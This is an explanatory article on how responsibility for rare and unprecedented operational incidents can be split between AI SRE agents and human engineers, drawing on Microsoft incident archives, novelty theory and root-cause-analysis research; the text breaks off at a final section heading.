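# Dividing responsibility between AI agents and people for rare and unprecedented operational incidents

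## What operational incidents are and what there is to divide

An operational incident is an event that disrupts or degrades a running service or system and needs a response. A payment system starts rejecting cards, a hospital's drug pumps stop reporting to the nurses' station, a cloud provider's database becomes unreachable. People used to do nearly all of the responding, with scripts to help them. Increasingly they share the work with AI agents. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that investigates with tools and may act on the running system. Birol Yildiz, who heads the German incident-software company iLert, separates agents from ordinary automation in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*: a scripted workflow follows fixed steps, while an agent runs a language model in a loop and picks its own next step. (SRE stands for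 site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping large online services running, and also for the engineers who practise it.)

Once an organisation has such an agent, it has to decide which incidents the agent handles and which go to a person. Most advice bases this decision on whether the incident is new. This is harder to apply than it sounds, as the invented example below shows.

### A Friday evening at an online shop

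Suppose an online shop takes card payments through an outside provider. At 19:42 on a Friday, an alert fires because more than 2 percent of checkouts have failed for five minutes. Staff now know that some customers cannot pay, but not why. It is good practice for alerts to work this way. In *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's methods, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise teams to alert on symptoms that customers feel, because measurements of a system's internal behaviour correspond poorly to harm to users and break when the software changes.

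The alert reaches the agent and the phone of the on-call engineer, the person currently assigned to respond to alerts. The agent starts with triage, working out how bad the problem is and who has to deal with it. It reads the telemetry (the measurements, logs and request traces that a running system produces) and reports that one checkout in six is failing while browsing still works. It then moves to diagnosis and finds that the payment service has used up its connections to the database. The same thing happened four times in the past year, each time after a faulty release, and the shop's engineers wrote a runbook for it (written instructions for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of failure). The agent proposes the restart described in the runbook, and the engineer, who has been at the laptop for about a minute, approves it.

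Checkouts recover for nine minutes and then fail again. The engineer looks for a faulty release, but there has been none all week. The telemetry shows that a payment provider has been slow since six o'clock. The shop's software repeats any payment request that gets no answer within two seconds, and every repeat takes up another connection. A discount feature from September holds each connection open a little longer. The engineer is not yet sure how these are related but switches off the discount feature, and by 20:31 customers can pay.

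That last step is a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not anyone understands the cause. Responders often mitigate before they know the cause. During the outage of 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, engineers reduced the impact at 13:05 by moving two services back to an older version of the failing software. They did not feel confident about which file had triggered the failure until 13:37 (Cloudflare, 2025).

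The following week the shop's team writes a review and names a root cause, the underlying fault or combination of faults that an investigation identifies as the origin of an incident. In *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer, who leads Google's incident-management programme, distinguishes the root cause from the trigger. If gas leaks into a house for hours and the house blows up when somebody flips a switch, the leak is the root cause and flipping the switch is the trigger. At the shop, the root cause was the combination of the repeated requests and the discount feature, both there since September, and the trigger was the slow provider. The team also finds damage that nobody noticed on the night. The restart had cut off payments halfway through, the software sent them again, and forty customers paid twice.

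### Recurring, rare and unprecedented incidents

A recurring incident, like the four earlier outages at the shop, has a cause that has appeared often enough for responders to have a tested response. A rare incident has a cause that has appeared before, but too seldom to give much data or practice. If the cooling in the shop's server room failed once, three summers ago, there may be one write-up and one colleague who remembers it. An unprecedented incident has a cause, or a combination of causes, that matches nothing in the records available to the responder. Every part of Friday's incident was familiar, but the combination was unprecedented. Now that the review is in the records, a second occurrence would be classed as rare.

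Safety researchers have a similar scale by Ron Westrum, which Hollnagel (2008) summarises in *From regular threats to unexampled events*. Regular threats, such as medication errors that affect a single patient, occur so often that the organisation learns how to respond. Irregular threats are one-off events that can each be imagined, but there are too many, of too many kinds, to prepare a response to each, so people have to improvise. Apollo 13 is the standard example. Unexampled events, such as Chernobyl, lie outside anything the organisation has experienced.

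The two scales do not quite match. Apollo 13 matched nothing in the records, which makes it unprecedented in the sense used here, yet Westrum puts it in the middle because people could have imagined it. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017) draws on Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational surprises, which fit the responder's existing understanding of how the world works, and fundamental surprises, which contradict it. The shop's Friday was a situational surprise, because nothing in the explanation was strange once the engineer had laid the parts side by side. An agent or a person who has never met a particular case may still have all the knowledge needed to work it out, so knowing that a case is unprecedented is not enough to judge how hard it will be.

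The share of incidents in each category also depends on the organisation (how often new causes turn up in practice has to be checked in incident archives). Walcer quotes Ben Treynor, a Google vice president, as saying he only wants new incidents, meaning that a team should fix what it has already seen. An organisation that followed this literally would leave an agent for recurring incidents with less and less to do.

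### New to whom, and new in what

Because the definition refers to the records available to the responder, the same failure can be unprecedented for one responder and routine for another. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, make this exact. Take the present state of the world, w′, and measure its dissimilarity D from every state w that the agent has experienced so far. The state is new if even the nearest past case is too far away:

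min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in the agent's experience.

Someone has to choose D and the threshold δ, and the right choice depends on the task. If the shop describes Friday's incident only as "the payment service ran out of connections", it has happened four times before, but with enough detail, every incident is unique.

Whether an incident is novel depends as much on whose experience counts as on the threshold. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that if novelty means novelty to an agent, two agents face the "same" novelty only if they have identical histories. The shop's agent and its on-call engineer do not. A failure may be new only to the model. Yildiz gives the example of a service that hits its limits at midnight, when scheduled jobs run, and sometimes crashes. A team can know this for years without writing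 it down, and an agent from outside has no way to know it. A failure may also be new only to the organisation. A young company may never have had a security certificate expire before, but a language model has encountered the problem in hundreds of public accounts. It is harder to be certain that a failure is new to everyone, but companies that build their own infrastructure regularly have such failures, because nobody else runs the system that broke.

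A failure can also have new symptoms but an ordinary cause. In the Cloudflare outage, a routine change to database permissions doubled the size of a configuration file, which then exceeded the limit of the software that read it and made the software crash. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, sometimes from updated machines and sometimes not, so the network kept failing and recovering, which internal errors rarely cause. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

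The reverse case has everyday symptoms and a new cause. At iLert, customers' public status pages stopped showing fresh metrics because engineers had written a network rule so broad that it cut the metrics service off from its own database. They had written the rule to fix a weakness that hired security testers had found. Yildiz remarks that no runbook would have contained this.

Other incidents are new combinations of familiar faults, like the shop's. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a large one at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Two copies of a program that updates network addresses were running simultaneously, as designed. One ran unusually slowly and overwrote a newer plan with an outdated one. The other had just finished and was deleting outdated plans, so it deleted the one now in use. That left a major database service with no address. When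 engineers restored the address, a second system tried to re-register an enormous number of servers at once, could not finish before the attempts expired, and queued them all again. AWS states that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several mitigations before a combination of throttling and selective restarts worked.

Boult and colleagues name several ways an agent's view of the world can differ from the world itself. Imperceptible novelty is a new state of the world that produces nothing new in the observations. Faux novelty is an old state that looks new. Ignored novelty is present in the world or in the observations, but the agent does not register it, for instance because it classifies the case as a familiar one. The shop's agent did this when it matched Friday's incident to the earlier outages, even though the slow provider was in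 the telemetry the whole time. If the shop had never recorded its provider's response times, the novelty would have been imperceptible, and a better agent would not have helped.

### Doing, deciding and answering

If the shop's managers ask on Monday who was responsible for what happened on Friday, they may be asking several questions at once. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in dividing "A is responsible for O" into four senses. A may be a cause of O, hold a role that brings tasks or duties, be liable to legal sanction for O, or be morally responsible for it. They argue that an AI system can only be a cause and hold tasks. No legal system treats it as a legal person, and they argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the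 right reason, but the disagreement hardly matters to the shop, since an agent has no money to refund and no job to lose.

For incident work, a more useful division separates three things that an organisation can assign to different parties. The first is doing the work, such as reading logs, forming hypotheses and carrying out a restart. The second is authority, the right to decide what happens to the running system. The third is answerability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, which covers both the legal and moral senses of responsibility in Porter and colleagues' scheme. That scheme does not list authority separately, but incident teams are careful about it. A host of Google's podcast has heard colleagues say that whoever carries the pager has director-level authority until the incident is over. Teams also separated authority from doing the work well before AI agents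 arrived. In the structure that Crume and colleagues describe, an incident commander coordinates the response while an operations lead works on the mitigation, and neither role follows the normal reporting chain.

On Friday the agent did most of the early work but had no authority, because the restart needed the engineer's approval. If the shop had let it restart services without asking, as some operators do, it would have held a little delegated authority. Either way, it would not have been answerable for the outcome. Porter and colleagues count anything as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that definition, the agent's proposal, the engineer's approval and the code that sent the payments again all caused the forty double payments. But the shop owes the forty refunds, and someone there has to explain what happened. Blameless reviews,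 which Crume and colleagues call a core tenet, protect the engineer from punishment for an honest mistake so that people will speak openly, but they do not remove the shop's obligation to refund its customers and explain the error.

The engineer had formal authority over the restart but only about a minute to use it.

### The common rule and its three assumptions

*How AI Agents Are Redefining the SRE Role*, published in November 2025 by PagerDuty, whose software routes alerts to on-call staff, sets out the usual division of responsibility by sorting incidents into tiers. Agents detect, diagnose and repair recurring incidents with known fixes, and people read the reports afterwards. When an incident is partly understood, the agent recommends what to do and a person approves it. Engineers lead on "novel or complex issues" while agents collect context and handle communication. Similarly, Budichenko's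 *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a 2026 engineering conference, recommends trusting agents with triage and pattern recognition and having people verify novel incidents and final decisions. *What is an AI SRE agent?*, updated by the vendor incident.io in November 2026, divides responsibility by risk, with a person usually approving anything dangerous. The common rule is that the agent handles recurring incidents and a person owns new ones, meaning that the person has authority over the incident and is answerable for it, even if the agent continues to fetch evidence.

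The rule is attractive because recurring incidents have tested responses and people dislike getting up at night to restart a server. But it rests on three assumptions, each of which could be false.

Dividing incidents by novelty assumes that someone or something can recognise a new case in time. Any such division needs a deferral rule, which sets out when the agent handles a case and when it hands it over, and a rule based on novelty has to detect novelty. PagerDuty describes what happens in each tier but gives no method for telling which tier an incident belongs to. Boult and colleagues hold that in general only an oracle, with access to the whole history and the true measure of dissimilarity, can determine that a state of the world is new. The agent at the shop took its incident for a recurring one, and the evidence against that came nine minutes after the restart. Cloudflare's human engineers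 also began with the wrong category.

The rule also assumes that agents do worse than people on new cases. This is a claim about generalisation, which is how well a system performs on cases it did not learn from, and testing it requires evidence about people as well as agents. Yildiz takes the opposite view, that an agent that can reason through logs and recent changes is most useful in new incidents, because that is where runbooks fail. He sells such an agent, and he concedes that iLert can time its agent's diagnoses precisely but cannot measure their accuracy as well, because customers seldom press the feedback buttons. For people, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's report cites a NASA review of voluntary aviation reports, in which flight crews handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7 percent of the others. Crews choose what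 to report, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller before we could assume that people handle new emergencies well.

Finally, the rule assumes that the person is ready to take over. In a handover, the agent passes an incident and any evidence about it to a person, who needs time, practice and a usable account of what the agent has already tried. Porter and colleagues test any assigned role by whether its holder can perform it with the support available, and their example of a role that fails is a person expected to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly. Budichenko's slides list two further problems: senior engineers who have lost skill by relying on the agent, and reviewers who rubber-stamp whatever it suggests. The shop's engineer did well on Friday after the first minute, but had dealt with all four earlier outages by hand. Under the common rule, the next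 engineer will not have had that practice.

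## Incident archives: how often failures repeat and how often they are new

How much work the common rule leaves to people depends on how many incidents are new. Companies could count new incidents in their own records, but few publish the counts. The two most useful counts both come from Microsoft.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied a year of incidents at Transport, the Microsoft service that moves about 150 billion emails a day. They were building RCACopilot, which uses a language model to suggest root causes. Experienced on-call engineers sorted all 653 incidents by hand into root-cause categories. The category was new in 163 of them (24.96 percent), or about three a week.

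The other incidents tended to repeat quickly: 93.8 percent of recurrences came within 20 days. Chen and colleagues give ten categories as examples, with severity 1 the worst:

| Cause | Severity | Times in the year |
|---|---|---|
| A server used up its network ports | 2 | 27 |
| A network problem cut off the authentication service | 3 | 22 |
| A bug in the code | 2 | 15 |
| Spammers created masses of bogus accounts | 2 | 11 |
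| A customer entered an invalid setting | 2 | 11 |
| A configuration service could not update settings | 2 | 9 |
| Too many messages queued for delivery | 2 | 6 |
| An invalid certificate replaced the working one | 1 | 3 |
| An attacker exploited a remote administration tool | 1 | 2 |
| A disk was full | 2 | 2 |

Several of these came in bursts. All 22 authentication failures fell within a week, and the 11 invalid settings within 15 days. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first response sometimes did not fix the cause, or that an outside service kept failing. An agent that remembers an earlier incident already has useful information when such an incident repeats. But the 22 authentication failures may also be one problem that nobody had fixed yet.

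### What the 25 percent counts

Chen and colleagues give the certificate failure, the attack and the spammers as examples of new causes. Those categories occurred 3, 2 and 11 times, so "new" seems to mean the first occurrence of a category, which would make 163 the number of different categories in the archive. The 163 could instead be incidents whose categories occurred only once. That reading fits the source of the number, a chart of category frequency, but it doesn't fit the three examples.

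The number of incidents counted as new depends on when the count starts. If it starts in January, the first incident of the year counts as new whatever its cause, and so do many in the following weeks, including failures that the engineers may have known about for years.

For the other Microsoft archive, *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 services of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It went through the incidents in chronological order and added a cause to its list only when no existing one fitted. The list grew to 346 causes, an average of 17 new causes per 100 incidents, but in the most recent quarter the rate was only about 5 per 100. The rate at Transport probably fell during its year too, but we can't tell from the published total by how much.

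The two archives also differ in whose past incidents determine whether a cause is new. A cause that is new to one Azure team may have been on the list for a year because another team had already seen it. The 5 per 100 is therefore closer to "new to the company", and the 25 percent is closer to "new to the team". An agent that can search the whole company's records should encounter fewer new causes than one that sees only its own team's.

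Finer categories would raise the share of incidents that count as new. Transport's engineers filed 15 incidents under "code regression". If those were 15 different bugs, giving each its own category would raise the share from 25 to 27 percent. The authentication failures all came within a month, as did the invalid settings and the delivery queues, and counting each group as one incident would raise the share from 25 to 26 percent. These changes are small, but they involve only four categories out of perhaps 163. Broader categories would lower the share. The 346 Azure causes fall under ten broad themes, such as deployment, load and authentication, and almost no incident would be new at that level.

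All of this depends on the labels being right. Dogga and colleagues looked at about 1.7 million root-cause analyses from across Microsoft and found that engineers had labelled about 20 percent "Other", the label a new cause is likely to get. They also checked 1,241 reports by hand and found that 29 percent of the labels were wrong.

### Estimating the chance that the next incident is new

For planning, a team needs to know how likely the next incident is to be new, which is a different number from the share of first occurrences in the past. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

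P(next incident is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N

N₁/N estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the archive, where N is the number of incidents in the archive and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. With 200 incidents and 30 kinds seen once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15 percent.

Removing each of the 200 incidents from the archive in turn shows why this works. The other 199 include an incident of the same kind unless the removed one was a one-off, so in 30 cases the rest of the archive would have been no help. If the next incident comes from the same mixture of causes, it should behave like one of those removed. If the 200 incidents fell into 60 kinds, counting first occurrences would give 30 percent, twice the Good–Turing estimate.

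For Transport, the estimate is 25 percent if 163 is the number of one-off incidents. If 163 is instead the number of categories, at least the ten in the table occurred more than once, so at most 153 were one-offs and the estimate is at most 23 percent, possibly much lower.

The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that the mixture of causes stays the same. Dogga and colleagues give the example of a service that moves to containers (a way of packaging software so that it runs the same on any machine) and starts to have container-related failures. The old archive has no such failures, so the estimate is too low just after the move. Repairs also make it too low, because the causes that a team has removed stay in the archive but cannot return. Bursts lower it too, since 22 repeats in a week add 22 to N and nothing to N₁. A freeze on new releases over Christmas would probably make the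 estimate too high. A team can check how large the error is by making the estimate at the end of each month and comparing it with the percentage of incidents that are new in the next month.

Even a good estimate of how often incidents are new would not have helped the online shop's agent on Friday evening, because a rate measured over many nights doesn't show whether that night's incident was new.

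### Familiar causes in new combinations

Counting incidents by category treats each one as having a single cause, which Dogga and colleagues think is a mistake. In one of their cases, a single customer sent a service 60 times the load it could handle, and the service went down. The engineer who wrote the report labeled the incident "Service – Load Threshold", which was accurate but incomplete. Neither the customer's side nor the service had any throttling, failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and no monitor caught the early signs. The team also could not see its measurements, because they were stored with the service that had failed. A deferral rule based only on the label would have treated this as an ordinary overload.

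Such cases are common. About three quarters of the Azure incidents had more than one contributing factor, about half had four or more, and the average was 3.6. But nearly all the factors in Azure outages are familiar by now, as they were at the shop. In the latest quarter, only about one factor in 70 was new to the list.

It is harder to say how many of the combinations are familiar. There are nearly 600 million ways to choose four causes from 346, but some causes occur together far more often than others. A faulty code change and a missing alert appeared together in 15 percent of incidents. The rate of 5 per 100 covers only new causes. New combinations also count as unprecedented, so the share of unprecedented incidents is probably a good deal higher.

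Many causes on the list are also rare. In the 1,120 labelled reports that Dogga and colleagues used to train and test an automatic labelling tool, 68 percent of the causes had fewer than ten examples. A large group of failures therefore falls between the familiar and the never seen, with only a few recorded cases of each.

Some new failures may also be imperceptible in Boult and colleagues' sense. Insufficient telemetry contributed to 18 percent of the Azure incidents, and a missing alert contributed to 34 percent.

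### What public reports add

Outsiders cannot search Microsoft's archives. The largest public collection is the Verica Open Incident Database (the VOID), which gathers companies' published reports on their own software failures. It holds about 10,000 reports from some 600 organisations, but most contain too little detail to make it a good source for estimating how often incidents are new.

Aldea's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, started from about 1,300 VOID reports dated 2022 to 2024. The typical report stated that a service had a problem and that the company had resolved it. Aldea dropped every report under 750 characters, which left 348 reports, 313 of them from 2022. When Verica launched the database, it found that only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause, which is needed to tell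 whether a failure is new.

The longer reports suggest that broad patterns repeat across companies. Aldea used a language model to extract the cause, impact and remedy from each report, and grouped similar reports. The groups included outages from lack of capacity and slowdowns from code defects. Over half of the incidents came from software changes.

For the VOID's 2024 report, *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "load balancer", "retry storm" (a flood of repeated requests) and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, which a first round of coding cut to 189. The coding covered whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution, and whether people had to intervene by hand, which they did in 75 percent of the incidents. The VOID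 (2024) adds in a summary that automation often played several roles in the same incident and sometimes interfered with the logs engineers needed to understand what was happening.

Nash's count shows that automation is often part of the failure that people are called in to fix. An agent that diagnoses incidents therefore has to consider other automated systems, and its own earlier actions, as possible causes. Companies seldom publish a report about a fault that their software repaired in seconds, so the count misses most successes and does not show that automation fails three times out of four. The search terms also describe load balancers and release pipelines, not AI agents that reason about evidence, and the coding did not record whether the cause was new.

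### Whether new incidents are also the severe ones

If new incidents were usually the worst ones, then under the common rule people would handle a small share of the incidents, but the ones that cause most of the damage. Transport's table offers some evidence for this. The two most severe categories occurred 2 and 3 times, while those at severity 2 occurred about 12 times on average. But the researchers picked these ten examples, and the full disk, at severity 2, was as rare as the attack.

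Another plausible explanation is that teams fix the causes they have to write about. Microsoft requires a written post-incident report only for high-severity incidents, so these fixes would make severe failures rare even if new causes were no more harmful than familiar ones.

The Azure archive is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Serious outages there come mostly from familiar faults, though these may combine in new ways. All 2,051 incidents were high-impact, yet by the end only about one in 20 required adding a new cause. Bugs in recent code changes were the most common factor after missing alerts, at 25 percent.

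The data are too thin to say whether a new incident is likely to be worse than a familiar one. Azure incidents involving human error or a missing procedure took 123 hours on average to mitigate. Those involving data-centre events, which made up only 4 percent, took 70 hours, but performance problems, which were nearly as rare at 6 percent, took 16. Mitigation time is also a doubtful measure of harm, since The VOID found in 2022 that the duration and severity of incidents were not correlated. The VOID's own severity data are patchy. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker for the project explains that it records severity only where it is available, typically from companies' status pages.

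### What remains after a team fixes the repeats

Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, a podcast episode for reliability engineers, opens with the wish "may all your incidents be novel", the same hope as Treynor's. If a team fixed every cause after its first appearance, each kind of incident would appear in the archive only once, so N₁ would equal N and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is new would be 100 percent. The team might have very few incidents, but it would have no tested response for any of them.

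Most teams are partway there. If 30 of the 200 incidents in the earlier archive are new and take four hours each, and the 170 repeats take half an hour each, the average is just over an hour. If the team then eliminates half of the repeats, new incidents rise from 15 to 26 percent of the total, and the average rises to about 1.4 hours. Someone who looked only at the average would think the team had got worse, even though it now spends 42.5 fewer hours on incidents in total.

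Something like this may be happening in practice. Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox* quotes Bob Davis of Plutora, a firm that collects operational data, who saw the average time to resolve incidents rise as customers became more sophisticated. It also cites software vendors, including Atlassian and Zendesk, as saying that known errors are becoming less common. These are anecdotes from companies with products to sell, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

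An agent that handles repeat incidents affects engineers' workload the same way a permanent fix does, because the incidents that still reach them are more often new and take longer on average to resolve. But the agent leaves the cause in place, and once a restart no longer wakes anyone, there is less pressure to remove it. A permanent fix has its own risk because it changes the software, and changes started over half of the incidents in Aldea's sample. The network rule that cut off iLert's metrics service, for example, was itself a repair.

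## How AI systems learn from past incidents and what carries over to new ones

An agent can draw on past incidents in four ways. Engineers can train a model on them, which stores the patterns in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The agent can look up similar incidents when an alert fires and read them before it answers. It can write a lesson or a playbook (similar to a runbook) after each incident. Or it can rely on a general language model, trained on public text about many other companies' outages, instead of the organisation's own records. Systems often combine these methods, but each fails differently when nothing in the records matches the new incident.

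### How RCACopilot looked up the past

RCACopilot, the tool for which Microsoft's engineers sorted the 653 Transport incidents, is now old. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and answered one question per incident instead of investigating by itself. It is still a good example of how lookup works, because Chen and colleagues describe every step.

When an alert fires, the tool runs a workflow that engineers have built for that type of alert, which gathers logs, error traces and measurements. If nobody has built one, the tool can do little, and that already excludes some new failures. A language model condenses the results to between 120 and 140 words. A much smaller model, trained on the team's own past incidents, turns the full text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that lie close together. The tool then compares the new incident a with each past incident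 b:

similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + ‖a − b‖) × e^(−α|T(a) − T(b)|)

The distance between the two vectors is ‖a − b‖, so the first factor is 1 for identical texts and shrinks towards 0 as the texts diverge. T is the date of an incident, and α is 0.3 and sets how fast older incidents lose weight. Chen and colleagues give no unit for the time gap, but since T is a date, the gap is presumably in days. If so, the time factor is 0.55 after two days, 0.12 after a week and 0.0025 after 20 days.

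Ranking past incidents by recency as well as similarity suits an archive in which most recurrences came within 20 days, but it makes rare incidents hard to retrieve. A perfect match from 20 days ago ranks below an incident from yesterday unless the vector for yesterday's incident is almost 300 units from the new one's. If a disk last filled up in spring, the system has practically no chance of retrieving that incident in autumn.

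RCACopilot takes the five most similar incidents from the ranking, each from a different category, and puts them into a multiple-choice question for GPT-4. GPT-4 has to pick the one most likely to share the new incident's root cause. The first option is always "Unseen incident", and if GPT-4 picks it, the tool can create a new category name. An engineer reviews the answer.

GPT-4 receives five of perhaps 163 categories, so choosing "Unseen incident" only means that none of those five fits. Transport had nearly two incidents a day, so the past week's incidents could easily fill all five places. If the right precedent is eight months old, the lookup may leave it out. "Unseen incident" is then the best answer GPT-4 can give, even though the incident is rare rather than new and its solution is in the archive.

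### Two scores and the rare causes

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on a quarter of the incidents and measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the labels it assigned that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it assigned). The score was 0.766 across all the test incidents together and 0.533 when calculated for each category separately and then averaged.

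The two figures differ only in that the first weights each category by its number of incidents and the second weights all categories equally. Suppose a test has eight common categories with ten incidents each and 20 rare categories with one each. A system that gets nine out of ten incidents right in every common category, and 6 of the 20 rare incidents, is right in 78 percent of incidents, but its average across the 28 categories is only 47 percent. RCACopilot's scores show a similar gap, so it must have done worse on the small categories, though no published scores for individual categories show how much worse.

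Chen and colleagues give one example, and no accuracy figure, for causes that were new to RCACopilot. Many processes had crashed, and RCACopilot proposed a new category, "I/O Bottleneck". The engineers later filed the incident under "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues count the proposed category as essentially right, and it does point to the right part of the machine. But an engineer who believed it might look for heavy traffic when the remedy was to delete some files.

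The 0.766 may also be too favourable. Chen and colleagues do not say that they split the incidents by date. If the split was random, a burst such as the 22 authentication failures would be divided between the archive and the test set. The formula uses the time gap between two incidents but ignores which came first, so the tool could have looked up a failure from the day after the one it was diagnosing.

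### Training on old incidents

The other methods in the same test did far worse. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the old incidents (further training that changed its parameters) scored 0.103 over all incidents, and a conventional classifier scored 0.022. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many rare categories. With about 490 incidents to learn from and possibly 163 categories, each category had about three examples on average.

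GPT-4 scored 0.026 without any past incidents, but that result is hard to interpret. The model wasn't given the team's private category names, so it could diagnose a failure correctly and still get the label wrong, as with the full disk.

A classifier with a fixed list of causes has to choose one even when a new incident matches none of them. A fine-tuned language model can write anything, but it was trained to write the labels from past incidents.

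Training on past incidents can become much less useful even when a new failure is only partly new. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) reports an experiment that used 60 percent of the faulty components for each type of failure for training and the rest for testing. The training data therefore included every type of failure in the test, but not in the same components. Two existing models, DiagFusion and TVDiag, got much worse on every dataset, mainly because they had no useful representation of alerts that were missing from the training data. The paper's own model declined less, though it lost more accuracy in naming the type of failure than in locating it.

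What a model learns from past incidents seems to carry over better when the telemetry is in terms that mean the same thing on every system. The method in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) expresses a system's behaviour during an incident as a ratio to its normal behaviour. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained only on a bank's system, then diagnosed incidents in four new systems. In one of them it found the faulty component in 70.0 percent of incidents, as often as a competing model with 14 billion parameters. But the kinds of fault were mostly not new to the model, because the systems had faults such as processor load and network trouble in common. The model also received a list of the possible components and fault types for each system.

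Engineers can also train a model on its reasoning as well as its answers. In *OpsAgent*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for correct diagnoses and for sound arguments, using a larger model to grade the arguments. They tested it on OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures recorded in telecoms, banking and market systems. Training raised the share of fully correct answers from 8.3 to 10.5 percent. Written lessons without training raised it to 12.8 percent, and the two together raised it to 16.5 percent. They split the failures randomly between training and testing, so the results do not show how much of the gain extends to new causes.

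### The same-distribution assumption

Learning theory offers a guarantee for systems like these. Suppose that nobody adjusts the system during the test, and that the n test incidents are independent draws from some distribution of incidents. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The true error is the expected error rate on future incidents from the same distribution. RCACopilot was tested on about 163 incidents (by coincidence, also the number of new causes) and got roughly 23 percent of them wrong. For δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.096, so if the conditions held, we could be 95 percent confident that the true error was below 33 percent.

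This guarantee, like the Good–Turing estimate, no longer holds when the mix of causes changes, for example when a team moves a service to containers. Failures that could not have appeared in the test then become possible.

An unprecedented incident can also be a very unlikely draw from an unchanged distribution. The bound then still holds, but it only limits the average error, so a system can have a low average error and still get every new incident wrong. If 5 percent of incidents are new, getting all of them wrong instead of all of them right raises the overall error by only five percentage points.

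The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that the same causes keep coming back. The 22 authentication failures in one week at Transport are closer to one observation than to 22. With fewer independent observations, the bound is looser than the formula suggests.

Good results on old incidents are no evidence of how a system will handle new ones, so somebody has to test it on new incidents separately. The system won't necessarily fail on them.

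### Familiar parts and live evidence

Agents may well cope with many new incidents. Nearly all the factors in recent Azure outages were already on Microsoft's list, and an agent that knows the individual factors may be able to work out how they combined. Unlike a classifier, it can also check its guesses against the running system. For example, if it suspects that a slow payment provider is causing the failures, it can check whether the provider's response times have risen.

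*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that uses this kind of checking to respond to network attacks. The agent guesses the attacker's tactic, predicts which alerts should follow each possible response, and picks the response with the shortest simulated recovery. When the real alerts differ from the predicted ones, it revises its guess and plans again. On published incident logs, it reached recovery up to 23 percent faster than leading general models. But it has to choose its revised guess from a supplied list of common tactics. If the real tactic isn't on the list, the agent can detect that its predictions keep failing but can only switch to another wrong tactic.

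Li and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that hold out whole types of fault. Their agent, SDO, writes a playbook after each incident, along with a detector, a small program that watches for the same fault. They let it learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory, and gave it 30 incidents that repeated known faults with different details and 30 whose faults it had never met. An otherwise identical agent had no memory. The table shows how many incidents each agent solved completely, which meant finding the causes and repairing them:

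| Test incidents | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults, new details | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| New faults | 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Memory cut the agent's median time on known faults from 584 seconds to 282 but did not make it more accurate. It made no difference on new faults. A general agent solved more than half of the incidents for which it had no precedent, which supports the optimistic argument.

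Li and colleagues derived these faults from a benchmark of 90 deliberately introduced faults, such as wrong settings and broken dependencies. The faults were new to the agent's memory, but a language model has probably encountered most of them in public text. A fault in software that only one company runs would be a harder test.

The combinations in the tests were also easier to handle than the shop's. A test incident could contain several problems, but each would have been a fault without the others, so an agent could find and repair them one at a time. Even so, both agents sometimes repaired only some of them. At the shop, the repeated requests and the discount feature had done no visible damage since September and caused an outage only once the provider slowed down. An agent looking for something broken might have missed both.

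General investigative skill seems to transfer better than a procedure experts built for one set of problems. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared general coding agents with RCA-Agent, which was designed for the OpenRCA benchmark. On a different benchmark, RCA-Agent averaged 5.1 percent accuracy across four language models, while the general agents averaged 38.0 percent.

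The general agents lacked local knowledge. In one telecoms incident, an agent blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most. That counter is always noisy under load on this company's system, which the agent could not have learned from public text. The real cause was a container whose processor use had risen by a smaller amount, but from almost nothing.

Agents' bad investigative habits also carry over. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) catalogues how investigations went wrong in 5,000 agent runs, and the same patterns appeared on two other benchmarks. A prototype that corrects them raised accuracy on those two benchmarks by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. This is encouraging for new incidents because an agent can learn to investigate better without having seen the cause before.

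### When a similar incident misleads

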